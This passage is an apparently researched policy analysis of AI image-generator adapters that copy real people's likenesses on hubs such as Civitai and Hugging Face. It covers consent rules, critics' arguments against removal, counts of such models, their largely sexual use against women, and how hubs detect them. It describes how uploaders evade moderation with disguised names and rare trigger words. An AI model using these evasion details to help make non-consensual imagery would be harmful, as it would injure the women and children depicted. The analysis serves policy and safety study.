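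Civitai's rule against models "based on" real people presumably covers a blend of two faces only if a viewer could recognise somebody in it. A literal reading would exclude every blend, but the phrase has to mean something narrower because developers train image generators on photographs of vast numbers of real people. On the narrower reading, the hub has nobody to protect if neither face is recognisable. If one is, Civitai would refuse the model, and a consent rule would require that person's agreement. Some uploaders would call a model a blend when nearly all of it was one woman, so moderators should judge it by the pictures it makes and ignore the description.

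A lookalike's model is trained on photographs of one person, but viewers recognise another. If a woman who resembles a famous actress trains a model on herself, Civitai's rule excludes it because she is real. The rule's wording would not cover a model of an invented face that resembled the actress by accident, though a moderator could hardly tell the two models apart.

Under a consent rule, if a woman resembles an actress, her own consent to a model of her face should normally be enough, since otherwise people would need a celebrity's permission to use their own faces. It should not be enough if the uploader puts the actress's name in the tags or imitates the actress's best-known costumes, because people will then use the model to depict the actress. *Facial Recognition*, a post on Civitai's feedback board, would go further and protect people even from likenesses that were "incidental or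 unintentional". That would be unfair to anyone who looks like someone famous.

A consent rule works worst for political satire. It would have nearly the same effect as Civitai's ban, which has no exception for satire, because few leaders would authorise a tool for mocking them. Either rule would exclude the models of Xi Jinping singing. A hub could exempt people who hold high office, but a model of a woman in office can help make a sexual image as easily as a model of an actress. A narrower exemption seems better, in which the hub accepts satirical pictures and lets people use the model on its own generator without releasing the file. Satirists who found that too restrictive could still train a model at home and publish the results elsewhere, although losing a shared tool would be a real drawback.

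### Proof of consent

In its May 2025 announcement, Civitai said it was working with industry partners on "consent-verification standards" that could allow compliant likeness models to return. Six months later, the company's *From Regex to Real-Time* listed detection of celebrities and other persons of interest among its defences against "unauthorized likeness use". The phrase suggests that some uses might be authorised, but Civitai did not describe how to obtain authorisation.

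According to the same post, Civitai had regained ordinary card payments the month before through a service called Civitai Green. It had done so without a consent system, so it probably had less commercial reason to build one than in May. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that it has launched a standard.

Other companies have written consent rules, but they do not amount to a system that a hub could adopt. 3DExport comes close to what Hawkins and colleagues proposed. Anyone who uploads an AI-generated likeness of a real person must have clear written authorisation that explicitly permits commercial distribution, and the site may suspend the account of an uploader who fails to produce it. But uploaders have to show it only on request, so a false claim of consent can go unchallenged until a moderator becomes suspicious. The site also has what it calls an absolute ban on sexual deepfakes,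 which would apparently exclude a sexual model of a performer even if the performer had licensed it.

A public register might spare hubs from collecting documents themselves. Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness* describes one, the Human Consent Registry, which is free to use and based on the principle that people's identities should remain their own intellectual property. To use such a register, a hub would have to match the face in a model to an entry before publishing the model. There is no sign that Civitai or Hugging Face does this.

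In *Facial Recognition*, the Civitai user proposed an opt-out instead. People could verify their identity, directly or through a representative, and declare that they did not want their likeness on the site at all. Makers of likeness models would supply matching photographs from their training data, and Civitai could refuse to publish models without them. The request was still marked as awaiting review about two years after the user posted it.

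An opt-out is much easier for a hub to run than a proof-of-consent requirement, and it would suit a famous actor with an agent. Like removal on request, it would not help a woman who has never heard of Civitai. It would also require the people who most want to keep their faces off the site to prove their identity to it.

A hub could verify who signed a consent form with the kind of identity checks that banks use. It would then hold identity documents for the people in its models, including adult performers with good reason to fear a leak. It would still have to confirm that the signer was the person the model reproduced, which depends on recognising a face in a file whose uploader may be lying. Until a system can do this reliably, a hub with a consent rule can either trust uploaders or, like Civitai, reject models even of people who have consented.

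## The view that removal by hubs is the wrong remedy

Some critics think hubs should not delete likeness models, whether or not the hubs can verify consent. Few of these critics defend sexual deepfakes, but they give three reasons against deletion as a way to prevent them: the files survive anyway, the bans also remove lawful work to satisfy card companies, and the models add little to what people can already do with other tools.

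### Futility

The argument is that copies of an adapter survive a takedown, so removal mainly punishes the sites that comply. It would also drive users from these sites, which at least have rules and somewhere to send a complaint, to sites that have neither.

Users who objected to Civitai's 2025 rules acted on this reasoning. Civitai had conceded that its ban on models of real people would be "frustrating for many creators and users", and the most visible protest was to save the site's models. Several users began doing so when Civitai first reported pressure from its payment company, and by late May their chat server had more than 100 members, according to 404 Media. In a separate Telegram channel devoted to making NCII, members urged one another to download models of real people before they disappeared. By July, archivists had put over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, 404 Media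 reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

People who wanted the models gone also had doubts about the ban. The 404 Media reporter who had spent two years documenting abuse on Civitai thought it was unlikely to slow the makers of NCII for long, because the people who trained the models could upload them to competing sites.

But some of the users' own remarks count against the argument. One archivist said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up", because Civitai had cut off access sooner than the group expected. A prolific maker of abusive images in the Telegram channel complained that the removals had really affected them. Both comments date from the first days of the ban, and the image maker may have found replacements by the summer. Still, the rush to back up models suggests that removal made some difference.

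The best reply is that a model is harder to find and use in an archive than on a popular website. Gorwa and Veale worried about Civitai because it gathered the tools in one place and made them easy to use for "an ex, stalker, abuser, or other motivated person". Removal may therefore deter a jealous former boyfriend with no interest in AI, even though a member of an archiving group will find another copy.

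The archivists' main destination was Hugging Face, a very mainstream hub, which also counts against the claim that removal feeds hidden sites. Transformer found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the celebrity material there. The episode is good evidence that removal by one hub fails when the next hub accepts the files, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if both refused them.

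The futility argument therefore depends on how many would-be users find a model elsewhere after a hub removes it. If nearly all of them do, deleting it achieves very little. If half of them give up, deletion prevents a good deal of abuse even though the file still exists somewhere.

### Overreach, and who decides

Civitai's ban covered even fan art. Rules it had introduced shortly before went beyond real people, also forbidding images of firearms pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis, 404 Media reported. Read literally, the firearms rule would exclude scenes found in almost any western.

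Critics object to the breadth of such rules and to the fact that they come from payment processors, the companies that handle websites' card payments under the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. When Tensor.Art also restricted celebrity and pornographic models, 404 Media described the processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what sites can easily make available.

Civil-liberties groups made this complaint long before anyone applied it to AI models. After Visa and Mastercard cut ties with Pornhub over videos of underage and non-consenting people, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, accepted that sexual exploitation was a serious problem. But it argued that the card companies were the wrong bodies to deal with it, because they were unelected and had no expertise in difficult questions of speech. A website that loses both companies has few other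 ways to take payments, so their private rules work much like law. EFF noted that financial companies had previously cut off WikiLeaks and the independent book publisher Smashwords.

*MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how lawful material gets removed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a coalition of sex-worker and LGBTQ+ groups sent it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. A 2021 Mastercard policy required processors to register every adult site they served and certify that it had controls for taking down forbidden content. The site had to give Mastercard access to its content on request and report flagged material every month. It also could not "purport to offer" illegal content, which processors and sites took to cover consenting adults acting out a scene that looked non-consensual. Sites remove more than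 the rules require because Mastercard, processors and sites all gain little by defending a borderline video, and a site that guesses wrong may lose its ability to take cards.

The complaint cites a survey of 105 online adult creators in which 90% reported at least one harm from the policy, such as a closed account or interrupted payments. The Free Speech Coalition (2025), the adult industry's US trade association, described to bank regulators a survey of more than 600 adult-industry workers and businesses. Nearly two-thirds of those earning money in the industry had lost a bank account or other financial tool because of their work. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares may be lower, but the problem is almost certainly real. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, listed adult entertainment,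 along with firearms and coal mining, among the lawful sectors that large banks had restricted (OCC, 2025).

Pressure from payment companies can also affect material that has little to do with the original complaint. The subscription site Fansly effectively banned content from the furry fandom, whose members enjoy humanlike animal characters, because processors classed some of it as simulated bestiality, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*. In July 2025, the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid adult games after an Australian campaign group complained to payment companies. Itch.io users said LGBTQ+ books had disappeared in the same removals, Biometric Update reported. Fight for the Future, another digital-rights group, called the removals financial censorship in its petition *Don’t Let MasterCard and Visa Censor Games* and asked lawmakers to investigate.

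Mastercard rejected the charge in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites, and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network." That is hard to reconcile with its own rules, quoted by the free-speech group FIRE, which forbid anything illegal but also anything that in Mastercard's opinion "may damage the goodwill or reputation" of the company. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* offers a plausible explanation. Mastercard did not deal with Steam directly, but the processors that did cited its rule on "illegal or brand-damaging transactions" when they demanded removals.

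The US government has since adopted part of the critics' argument, mostly for reasons unconnected with pornography or AI. In March 2026 the FTC warned Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and Stripe against denying people service over their political or religious views. According to *The Debanking Minefield* (2026), a guide by the law firm Spencer Fane, a rule in force since June 9, 2026 stops bank supervisors from treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk in itself. But the rule constrains supervisors, and PC Gamer noted that the proposed version left financial companies free to make business decisions about their customers. The Free Speech Coalition had asked regulators to also stop banks from relying on the reputation-based policies of processors and card networks. Its *Adult Creators Continue to Experience Debanking* describes two performers who recently lost their accounts, although one of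 the banks denied that the performer's work was the reason.

Card companies can fairly reply that courts may hold them responsible for the payments they process. McGrady (2026), in *Court*, reported that a federal judge in California ruled in July 2026 that Visa must face claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and related sites. Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* adds that the judge dismissed the claims against the hedge funds that had lent money to Pornhub's parent company. Visa has not lost the case, but a company that can be sued over the payments it handles can hardly ignore what they are for. This legal risk justifies demanding strong controls against unlawful material, but it is a much weaker justification for banning portraits of film stars.

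These groups were defending adult performers, publishers and game makers, whose work involves consenting people or fictional characters, so they should not be counted as supporters of likeness models. Adult performers have reason to dislike both sides of this dispute, since payment rules threaten their income and uploaders make models of them without asking. A hub could accept everything EFF and the ACLU said about card companies and still decide, for its own reasons, to refuse models of people who had not consented.

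The claim that removal harms lawful users is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it fails to stop abusers. If copies are so easy to find that a ban barely inconveniences abusers, it should barely inconvenience fan artists either. Both claims can hold only if lawful users depend on the hub more than abusers do. That may be true of satirists, who want an audience, but it needs evidence.

The overreach argument relies on two factual claims. One is that a substantial share of the removed models had lawful uses that people cared about. The other is that payment companies demanded a ban this broad, but Civitai may have gone further than they required.

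### Marginal risk

The third argument concerns how much harm a model adds, and comes from a wider debate over whether companies should release the weights of their AI models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that theKEY question is a model's marginal risk, meaning the harm its open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. Evidence of possible misuse is therefore not enough to settle the debate. For example, restricting a language model makes nobody safer if the model only repeats facts about viruses that anyone can read on Wikipedia.

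Their 25-person team, which included a researcher at Hugging Face, set out six steps for estimating this:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of the harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

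When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, six turned out to be incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models had made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) a considerably worse problem, although they acknowledged older tools, including a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. They reasoned that people could fine-tune open models to depict a specific person, and that once somebody had shared the result, non-experts could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Users could also get around any safeguards. This reasoning counters a possible objection to removal by hubs, that deleting an adapter does not take away a new power because people made fake nudes with Photoshop long before Civitai existed.

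On defences, they distinguished base models from models tailored for abuse. They thought stopping the spread of base models was "generally not feasible", since many already ran on a phone or laptop, but that a crackdown on the distribution of models tailored to produce NCII was "feasible and warranted". So they used their own framework to support removal, at least for models made for abuse. A critic who wants to use the framework against removal has to show that something has changed since February 2024.

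Image editors can now make a fake nude of a person from one photograph, without an adapter, and Bouchaud and Semenzin found strong demand for this. For a week in 2026 they ran image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face that recorded users' requests and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and about 60% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Only 3.6% involved a recognisable individual. A language model classified the requests, and some of the people pictured may have been AI-generated. Even so, many people who want a fake nude of somebody they know probably no longer look for a likeness model.

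How much harm an adapter adds now depends heavily on what it is compared with. Compared with Photoshop, it adds a lot. Compared with training one's own adapter, it saves about half an hour, a small sum of money and the trouble of learning how. Compared with an AI image editor, it adds almost nothing for a single picture but still helps someone who wants many consistent pictures of the same woman. Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, so people can apply their method carefully and still disagree.

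Some of these editors run on Hugging Face, which weakens the updated argument, because a hub cannot reasonably excuse one tool by pointing to another that it also hosts. If a hub assesses each file on the assumption that all the others will remain available, each may seem to add little harm, even when removing them together would prevent a lot of abuse. It makes more sense to assess how much abuse a whole policy would add or prevent.

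Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework cannot settle release decisions alone, because it does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Models of private people are rarely used for fan art or satire, so even a small added risk could justify removing them.

This argument depends on the factual claim that people who lose access to a likeness model can get much the same pictures by other means, with about the same effort. The 3.6% figure gives some reason to doubt that. Requests to the editors overwhelmingly concerned people who were not recognisable, whereas the models on Civitai were mostly of film stars and minor internet celebrities, so the two kinds of tool may serve partly different users.

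### What the critics would do instead

Instead of action by card companies, EFF proposed education, support for victims and, where necessary, prosecution by the responsible authorities. Some who favour moderation by hubs also want prosecution or something like it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that fewer people on the mainstream internet would take an interest in non-consensual likeness models if regulators could act against those who make or use them.

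In a 2024 Teen Vogue article, five Hugging Face employees, including Mitchell and Luccioni, similarly recommended teaching teenagers about consent, asking websites and search engines to remove fake images, and changing the law. They also described two ways of protecting photographs before posting them. "Immunizing" a photograph changes its pixels imperceptibly so that an AI model cannot edit it as intended. "Poisoning" it adds patterns that disrupt a model trained on it. They admitted that the tools were imperfect. Neither method helps with photographs that other people have already saved, and both leave the work to the potential victim. The article did not discuss what Hugging Face should do about the models on its own site.

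Acting against the sites that carry the images has a clear advantage over inspecting model files, because a moderator can see the picture and the woman in it can recognise herself. It also leaves satire and fan art alone. But it begins only after somebody has made and posted the image, and a man who uses a fake nude to blackmail someone may never post it publicly. Prosecutors could charge him if the police can identify him. Kapoor and colleagues were unsure how well new laws would work, since people can share non-consensual intimate images through anonymous or encrypted channels.

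A government could do all of this while hubs also removed likeness models, so the alternatives do not by themselves count against removal. A hub's lack of resources does not count against it either, according to an AI Forensics researcher quoted in a July 2026 letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The researcher said that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not excuse the company from responsibility for the tools' "predictable outcomes". To show that removal is the wrong remedy rather than an incomplete one, critics would have to show that it harms lawful users more than it helps the people depicted.

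## How many such models there were and what they were for

That comparison depends partly on what people did with likeness models. Civitai's ban did little harm to lawful users if people mostly made sexual images of women who had not agreed, but if they mostly made fan art, it removed a lot of harmless work to prevent a smaller amount of abuse.

A model's capabilities, its uploader's stated purpose and its actual uses can differ. People who download an adapter of an actress may use it to make pornography or film posters, or may never open the file. Researchers have carefully counted the pages and done a little testing of what models can produce, but they know very little about what most downloaders made.

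### The count from December 2024

Hawkins and colleagues made the most detailed count, which covers Civitai in December 2024, about five months before the ban. They used the site's programming interface to collect all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times since Civitai opened in November 2022. Uploaders had also tagged 80% of the models "LoRA".

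The collection was growing fast. Users added almost 2,400 celebrity models in December. Monthly uploads had jumped in August, and the team suspects the reason was Flux, a new base model released that month.

The models were downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. The hundred most popular models accounted for only about 10% of the total, so a hub that removed just those would have left most of the activity untouched. The total counts downloads rather than users, so someone who saved 500 models is counted 500 times.

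Uploading was more concentrated. The models came from 2,804 accounts, an average of 12 each, but 1,397 of those accounts had posted only one. The other half therefore supplied about 96% of the collection. The most prolific user had posted 975 models, less than 3% of the total. This gives some support to banning bulk uploaders, but a hub would have needed to act against hundreds of accounts to make a large difference.

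Requests for models of real people were concentrated too. Ghosh and colleagues found that the most active fifth of requesters on Civitai had posted about 56% of the bounties for these models. The share was slightly lower for work-safe bounties in general (53%) and for sexual ones (49%).

### Almost all of them depicted women

Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models in the count by Hawkins and colleagues, 97 were of women, one was of a man and two were of mixed groups. Most depicted people who worked in film or television (46) or music (25), and another 13 depicted internet personalities.

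Because a hundred models is a small sample and the most popular ones may be unusual, the team labelled a much larger set by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, then dropped rarely used ones, with a cut-off of 250 total downloads on Civitai and 10 a month on Hugging Face. On Civitai they kept only adapters. This left 15,349 models. The team read each model's name and description to decide whether it reproduced a real person, and looked up unfamiliar names on Google.

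They reported that 2,083 did, although their separate figures for Stable Diffusion and Flux add up to 2,081. On either total, about 96% depicted women. In the Civitai part of the sample, models of women also received 98% of the downloads of likeness models. The team judged gender from names, which will have produced some errors, but far too few to change the result.

Civitai's users almost always chose women when they made models of real people, a larger imbalance than in the site's images as a whole. Wagner and Cetinic ran software that estimates age and gender on about 40,000 of those images, and it classified 86% of the people it detected as women. Such software makes mistakes, especially with stylised pictures, but most of the pictures users made were still of women.

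Only 4% of the models depicted men, which is some of the best indirect evidence of what the models were for. If people had made them mainly for fan art and satire, that share should have been far higher. Male actors, singers and footballers have plenty of fans, and political satirists would mostly choose men because most national leaders are men. The figures suggest that sexual interest lay behind most of the collection, but they do not show how often it led to nude images rather than glamorous portraits.

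### How large a part of the hobby this was

Likeness models were especially common among adapters for Flux. In the hand-labelled sample, 35% of Civitai's Flux adapters depicted real people, compared with 11% of its Stable Diffusion adapters. Among the Flux adapters uploaded in December 2024, the share was 44%.

The 44% figure appears to cover only adapters that had passed the 250-download threshold, and those from December had just a few weeks to do so. An adapter of a famous actress would probably reach 250 downloads faster than one for an obscure drawing style, so the share among all new Flux adapters may have been lower.

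People also downloaded likeness models less often, on average, than other models in the sample. Real people were depicted in 35% of Flux adapters, but those adapters received 21% of the downloads and 17% of the upvotes. For Stable Diffusion, likeness models were 11% of the adapters and received 8.5% of the downloads. The total of 14.9 million downloads therefore doesn't by itself show exceptional demand.

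### A second count, and who was in it

Wagner and Cetinic collected the public records of every model on Civitai up to January 19, 2025. The records included each model's creator, tags, download count and a yes-or-no field called "person of interest", which marks models of real people. This field presumably reflects the declaration that Civitai required from uploaders. It was set to yes for 33,804 adapters, about 15% of all the adapters on the site.

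The field does not give the person's name, so the researchers had to work it out. They did so in several steps:

1. They cleaned up each model's file name by removing version numbers, emojis and words such as "LoRA", and by turning disguised spellings back into ordinary letters.
2. They ran software that picks out personal names from text.
3. They gave each name, with the tags from the model's page, to three language models. Each had to supply the person's full name, gender, main country and up to three professions, or answer "unknown".
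4. They kept an answer only if at least two of the language models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender.
5. They removed fictional characters and models of several people, and merged all the models of the same person.

This produced a list of 8,243 people. Acting was the most common profession among both women and men, followed by performing in pornography for women and being a public figure for men. Most of the people came from rich countries, especially the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Many of the Japanese people were voice actors, which fits the popularity of anime on the site.

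The agreement rule makes the names on the list fairly reliable, but it also skews the list towards famous people, because a language model can identify only people about whom a good deal has been written. If someone had trained an adapter on photographs of a colleague, the three language models would probably have returned "unknown" and the colleague would have been left off the list. We therefore cannot use the list to work out how many private people had models made of them. We also cannot divide 33,804 by 8,243 to get the number of models per person, because the filtering removed an unknown number of models along with their subjects.

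### Why the totals differ

The two counts are within 2% of each other, but this is partly luck. The sets of models they cover must overlap heavily, but an uploader could add the tag "Celebrity" without declaring a real person, or declare a real person without adding the tag. The first count also included every type of model, whereas the second covered only adapters.

In July 2025 404 Media reported a much higher figure, saying that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after its ban. The number came from Wagner and Cetinic, who gave the reporter a list of the deleted models. By a rough calculation, new uploads account for much of the gap. If users had kept adding about 2,400 models a month, the total would have grown by roughly 10,000 between mid-January and the ban in late May, to around 44,000. The rest may have been complete checkpoints, models whose uploaders had not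 declared that they depicted a real person, or models of film characters with an actor's face, which the ban also covered.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted far fewer, placing only 935 models in its category for likenesses of real people. The study looked for models that their makers openly advertised for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict. It searched eight sites, including Civitai, Hugging Face and Tensor.Art, with 99 keywords taken from the hubs' own rules, such as "nudify", and used GPT-5 to read each model's page and sort the results. By the end of May 2026 it had found 23,947 models in all, about three-quarters of which advertised sexual content.

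| Count | Source | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,439 | Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | Civitai models with the tag "Celebrity" |
| 33,804 | Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Civitai adapters with the "person of interest" field switched on |
| At least 50,000 | Wagner and Cetinic, as reported by 404 Media | July 2025 | Models of real people that Civitai deleted after its ban |
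| 935 | Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | Models on eight sites that turned up in keyword searches and openly advertised a real person's likeness |

The ban explains part of the drop to 935, since Civitai had by then removed its likeness models. The search method probably explains much of it too, because a page with only an actress's name and a few portraits contains none of the words used to search for forbidden content. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that likeness models had become rare.

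### What tags and names reveal about purpose

Measured by tags, the share of celebrity models with a sexual purpose depends almost entirely on which tag is counted. In the December 2024 data from Hawkins and colleagues, 46 models were tagged "nsfw" and 77 were tagged "nude", together less than 0.4% of the collection. But 2,975 models (8.6%) were tagged "pornstar", and 4,998 (14.5%) were tagged "sexy".

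The 14.5% figure is hard to interpret because an uploader might use "sexy" for a model that makes pornography or for one that makes pictures of a singer in a short dress. Wagner and Cetinic also found the word on 21% of all models tagged "woman", compared with 1.3% of adapters tagged "man". So uploaders of celebrity models used it somewhat less often than uploaders of models of women in general.

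Fewer celebrity models may have had a sexual purpose, or their uploaders may have been more careful. Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so tagging a model of an actress "nsfw" risked drawing a moderator's attention. Uploaders of models of invented characters didn't have that worry. The second explanation is more convincing, because few uploaders used the most explicit tags even though explicit content was so common on the site. But if it is right, the tags can show only that some models had a sexual purpose, not how many.

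Names have the same weakness. In the hand-labelled sample, Hawkins and colleagues classed 257 of the likeness models (about 12%) as sexual, usually because the person depicted was an adult performer. None of the 130 sexual Flux models of real people had an openly sexual term in its name, though many had hints such as "(18+)". A model of an adult performer was quite likely meant for sexual images, but this count would not include a model of a film actress uploaded for the same purpose.

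Counting words in descriptions can also overstate how many models were intended for sexual use. The word "porn" occurred 765 times in the descriptions of celebrity models, but some of these were requests not to use the model for pornography.

Uploaders may not have thought to hide the training captions left inside the files, so the captions could reveal what uploaders concealed elsewhere. Among the popular models whose captions Wagner and Cetinic could read, about half had captions with at least one sexual term. That figure covers all kinds of models, including anime characters. Software usually writes the captions, and the most popular captioning programs draw on the vocabulary of an anime image board with many sexual words. The result therefore shows how sexualised the hobby's standard tools were, but not what pictures went into models of real people.

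Testing the models directly avoids the problem of concealment, but it only measures what they can do. Wang and colleagues generated images with 170 of the models they had found and had another AI model rate the images' harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the models scored 3.42 on average, compared with 3.07 for the unmodified base models. These averages combine every category, from gore to copyright infringement, so they are weak evidence about likeness models in particular. The small difference suggests that base models could already produce much of this content.

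### People who were not celebrities

"Celebrity" was a loose label on Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues found that 1,165 of the celebrity models had a tag for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for Twitch and 287 for TikTok. Some of the people depicted were hardly public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Wang and colleagues found 16 models of particular online creators that, according to their descriptions, were trained on images from the creator's own social media. In one case the sources included the woman's account on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for sexual content.

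Sexual use is a more plausible explanation for a model of someone with a few thousand followers than for a model of a film star, though admirers or would-be advertisers might also want models of lesser-known people. Models of people with no following are the most worrying, and both of the large counts were likely to miss them, because a man who trained a model on photographs of his former girlfriend would have had no reason to tag it "Celebrity".

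### What people made

Evidence on actual use has improved since mid-2025 because researchers have begun to study the places where people exchange sexual fakes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected posts from a 4chan board for adult requests over 41 days in early 2026. It identified 24,105 sexual fakes of real people, about a third of them videos, and found links to 864 adapters that reproduced a particular person and that their publishers openly described as sexual. These adapters depicted 492 people, and 98.6% of the adapters were of women.

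*It Takes a Forum* covers June to November 2025 in another part of 4chan, a long-running thread for making such images. Its researchers found 156 adapters there, made to depict 141 female celebrities. People mentioned adapters in 13,834 posts, more often than any other tool or resource.

It is harder to show that the adapters produced the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* used a commercial detector that estimates which base model made a picture. The detector attributed 36% of the fully synthetic celebrity images to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but only 18% of those of other people. SDXL was also the most common base for the adapters that people shared on the board. We would expect this pattern if people were using ready-made adapters for celebrities and other methods for everyone else, but the evidence is indirect because the detector cannot identify which adapter, if any, someone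 had loaded.

The two studies seem to conflict on who the victims were. On the request board, 56% of the fakes depicted people who were not celebrities. *It Takes a Forum* counted 6,098 posts in its thread requesting images of celebrities and only 190 requesting images of someone the poster apparently knew. The count used text alone, so it may have missed private people who appeared in a posted photograph but were not described. Different tools could also explain the gap. Members of the thread relied on adapters, which people tend to make and share for famous women, while users of the request board could post one photograph of anybody and ask a more skilled user to alter it.

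If that is right, hubs' likeness models contributed mainly to the abuse of famous and semi-famous women, while most private victims were targeted with tools that need no such model. The growth in fakes of private people would then be weak evidence about what likeness models were for.

Both studies show that people in these groups routinely used likeness models to make sexual images, but their data cannot establish what share of all likeness models or downloads were used this way. They counted about a thousand adapters, roughly 3% of the number on Civitai at the end of 2024. That is a minimum, because people could use an adapter without posting a link to it, and each study covered only one part of one forum for a limited time. On the other hand, these threads were for sexual fakes, so harmless uses would not appear there.

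Older surveys do not show what people used these models for. Wagner and Cetinic cite reports that 96% of deepfake content online was pornographic in 2019, and 98% of deepfake videos in 2023. The 2019 figure predates Stable Diffusion by three years. Both figures cover only fakes that people had put online, so they leave out pictures that fans kept private. The 2026 test of what people ask image editors to do covered tools that work without a likeness model.

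Civitai's own records could give a better idea of what likeness models were used for. Many images on the site list the models and adapters used to make them, so a researcher could in principle find every posted image made with a particular likeness model. By December 2024, 80% of new images on Civitai were above the mildest rating, up from 41% in January 2023, though the next rating up includes images that are only revealing or slightly violent. But Civitai officially barred sexual images of real people, so a study of posted images would understate how much likeness models were used to make them. It would also miss images that people made at home and never posted.

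There is no comparable evidence for lawful uses either. 404 Media noted that two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities. Nobody seems to have counted the satirical models or asked a sample of downloaders what they wanted. The claim that the ban destroyed much valued work has even less data behind it than the claim that most of the models served abuse.

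### Models of children

Some models of children are clearly meant for making sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such images from the internet, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts have repeatedly seen adapters in circulation, including some that offenders had trained on images of known victims. One dark-web forum they examined in December 2025 offered 202 models, some of identified abuse victims and others of child actors, influencers and young sports stars.

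This is strong evidence that offenders use the same technique as the makers of celebrity models, both on children whose pictures are public and on children who have already been abused. The analysts found these particular files on a hidden forum, and the finding is not evidence that mainstream hubs supplied them.

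## Whether a hub can recognise a model of a real person

Most counts of likeness models rely on names and tags from when Civitai allowed such models and uploaders had little reason to hide whom they depicted. Civitai announced a ban in May 2025, which gives uploaders a reason to hide this. The ban covers private individuals as well as celebrities, so moderators have to recognise models of women they have never seen, on pages that may not mention a name.

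Civitai's rule requires checking whether a model reproduces somebody on a list, such as a few thousand actresses, and also deciding whether an unfamiliar face belongs to any real person. The first task is fairly manageable, but the second is much harder because a realistic picture of an unknown woman looks much the same whether she exists or software invented her.

### Names, tags and descriptions

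The simplest check compares the text on a model's page with a list of names. It can work well when uploaders are open about what they are sharing, as many were when Hawkins and colleagues made their count.

Civitai relied heavily on text rules at the start of 2025. According to *From Regex to Real-Time*, the company's account from November 2025, it had written patterns that covered 18,000 concepts and their permutations, and it also ran users' prompts through an OpenAI moderation service. It has since extended text scanning to model descriptions, articles, comments and usernames. The 18,000 concepts had to cover every kind of forbidden content, and Civitai does not say how many of them were people.

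A name list misses a model if the uploader leaves out the person's name. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the information on Civitai's pages as often incomplete or misleading. Uploaders may also omit or disguise the trigger word, the word a user puts in a prompt to call up the subject of an adapter.

The text stored in a model's files only sometimes helps a hub recognise a model of a real person. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 image adapters from one large hub. About 21% contained a detailed training record, with information about the pictures and captions. Another 45% came from a program that recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word.

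Among the adapters with detailed records, 12.4% used a rare trigger word, such as a placeholder or a meaningless string of letters and digits. Most of these words were probably not chosen to hide the subject, since a popular training method attaches the subject to a rare word. But a filter that looks for names won't find one in such a word.

A hub cannot compile a list of all private people to check models against, and a model called "Emma" could depict a colleague, a character in a novel or nobody.

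### Faces in the sample pictures

Face-recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for faces in a database. The hub chooses how close counts as a match. With a stricter threshold, the software flags fewer people who merely resemble an actress but misses more pictures of her.

This check can identify a famous woman even if her name isn't on the page. But the uploader chooses the sample pictures, and Yuan and colleagues found that these were typically few, low-quality or missing.

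The check fails more completely for a private woman because her face is not in the database. If the software finds no match, the model may depict an invented person or a real one whom the hub has no record of. *Facial Recognition*, the proposal on Civitai's feedback board, addresses this by having the site tell uploaders when the person is missing from its detection data. Staff would then check the uploaders' matching photographs by hand before adding them. That would extend the database, but only with faces from uploaders willing to say whom they had copied. A hub could instead collect faces from social media, but it would then hold face data on millions of people who had never heard of it.

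### Civitai's system in November 2025

Civitai's text rules were also slow to change, because its engineers had to make each fix. In March 2025 the company began scanning generated images with a vision-language model, which can assess a picture against written instructions. Software from a company called Moonbounce let Civitai's policy staff rewrite a rule and test it on hundreds of images before using it on the site. When payment companies required several new content categories that April, Civitai introduced them within hours, and estimated that the same work would have taken weeks under the old system.

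In May, Civitai added a game called Knights of New Order, in which users rate images. Users now supply millions of ratings a month, which Civitai uses to correct individual mistakes and find weak points in its policies. The company also lists detection of celebrities and other persons of interest, and a partnership with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to find child sexual abuse material in generated and uploaded content.

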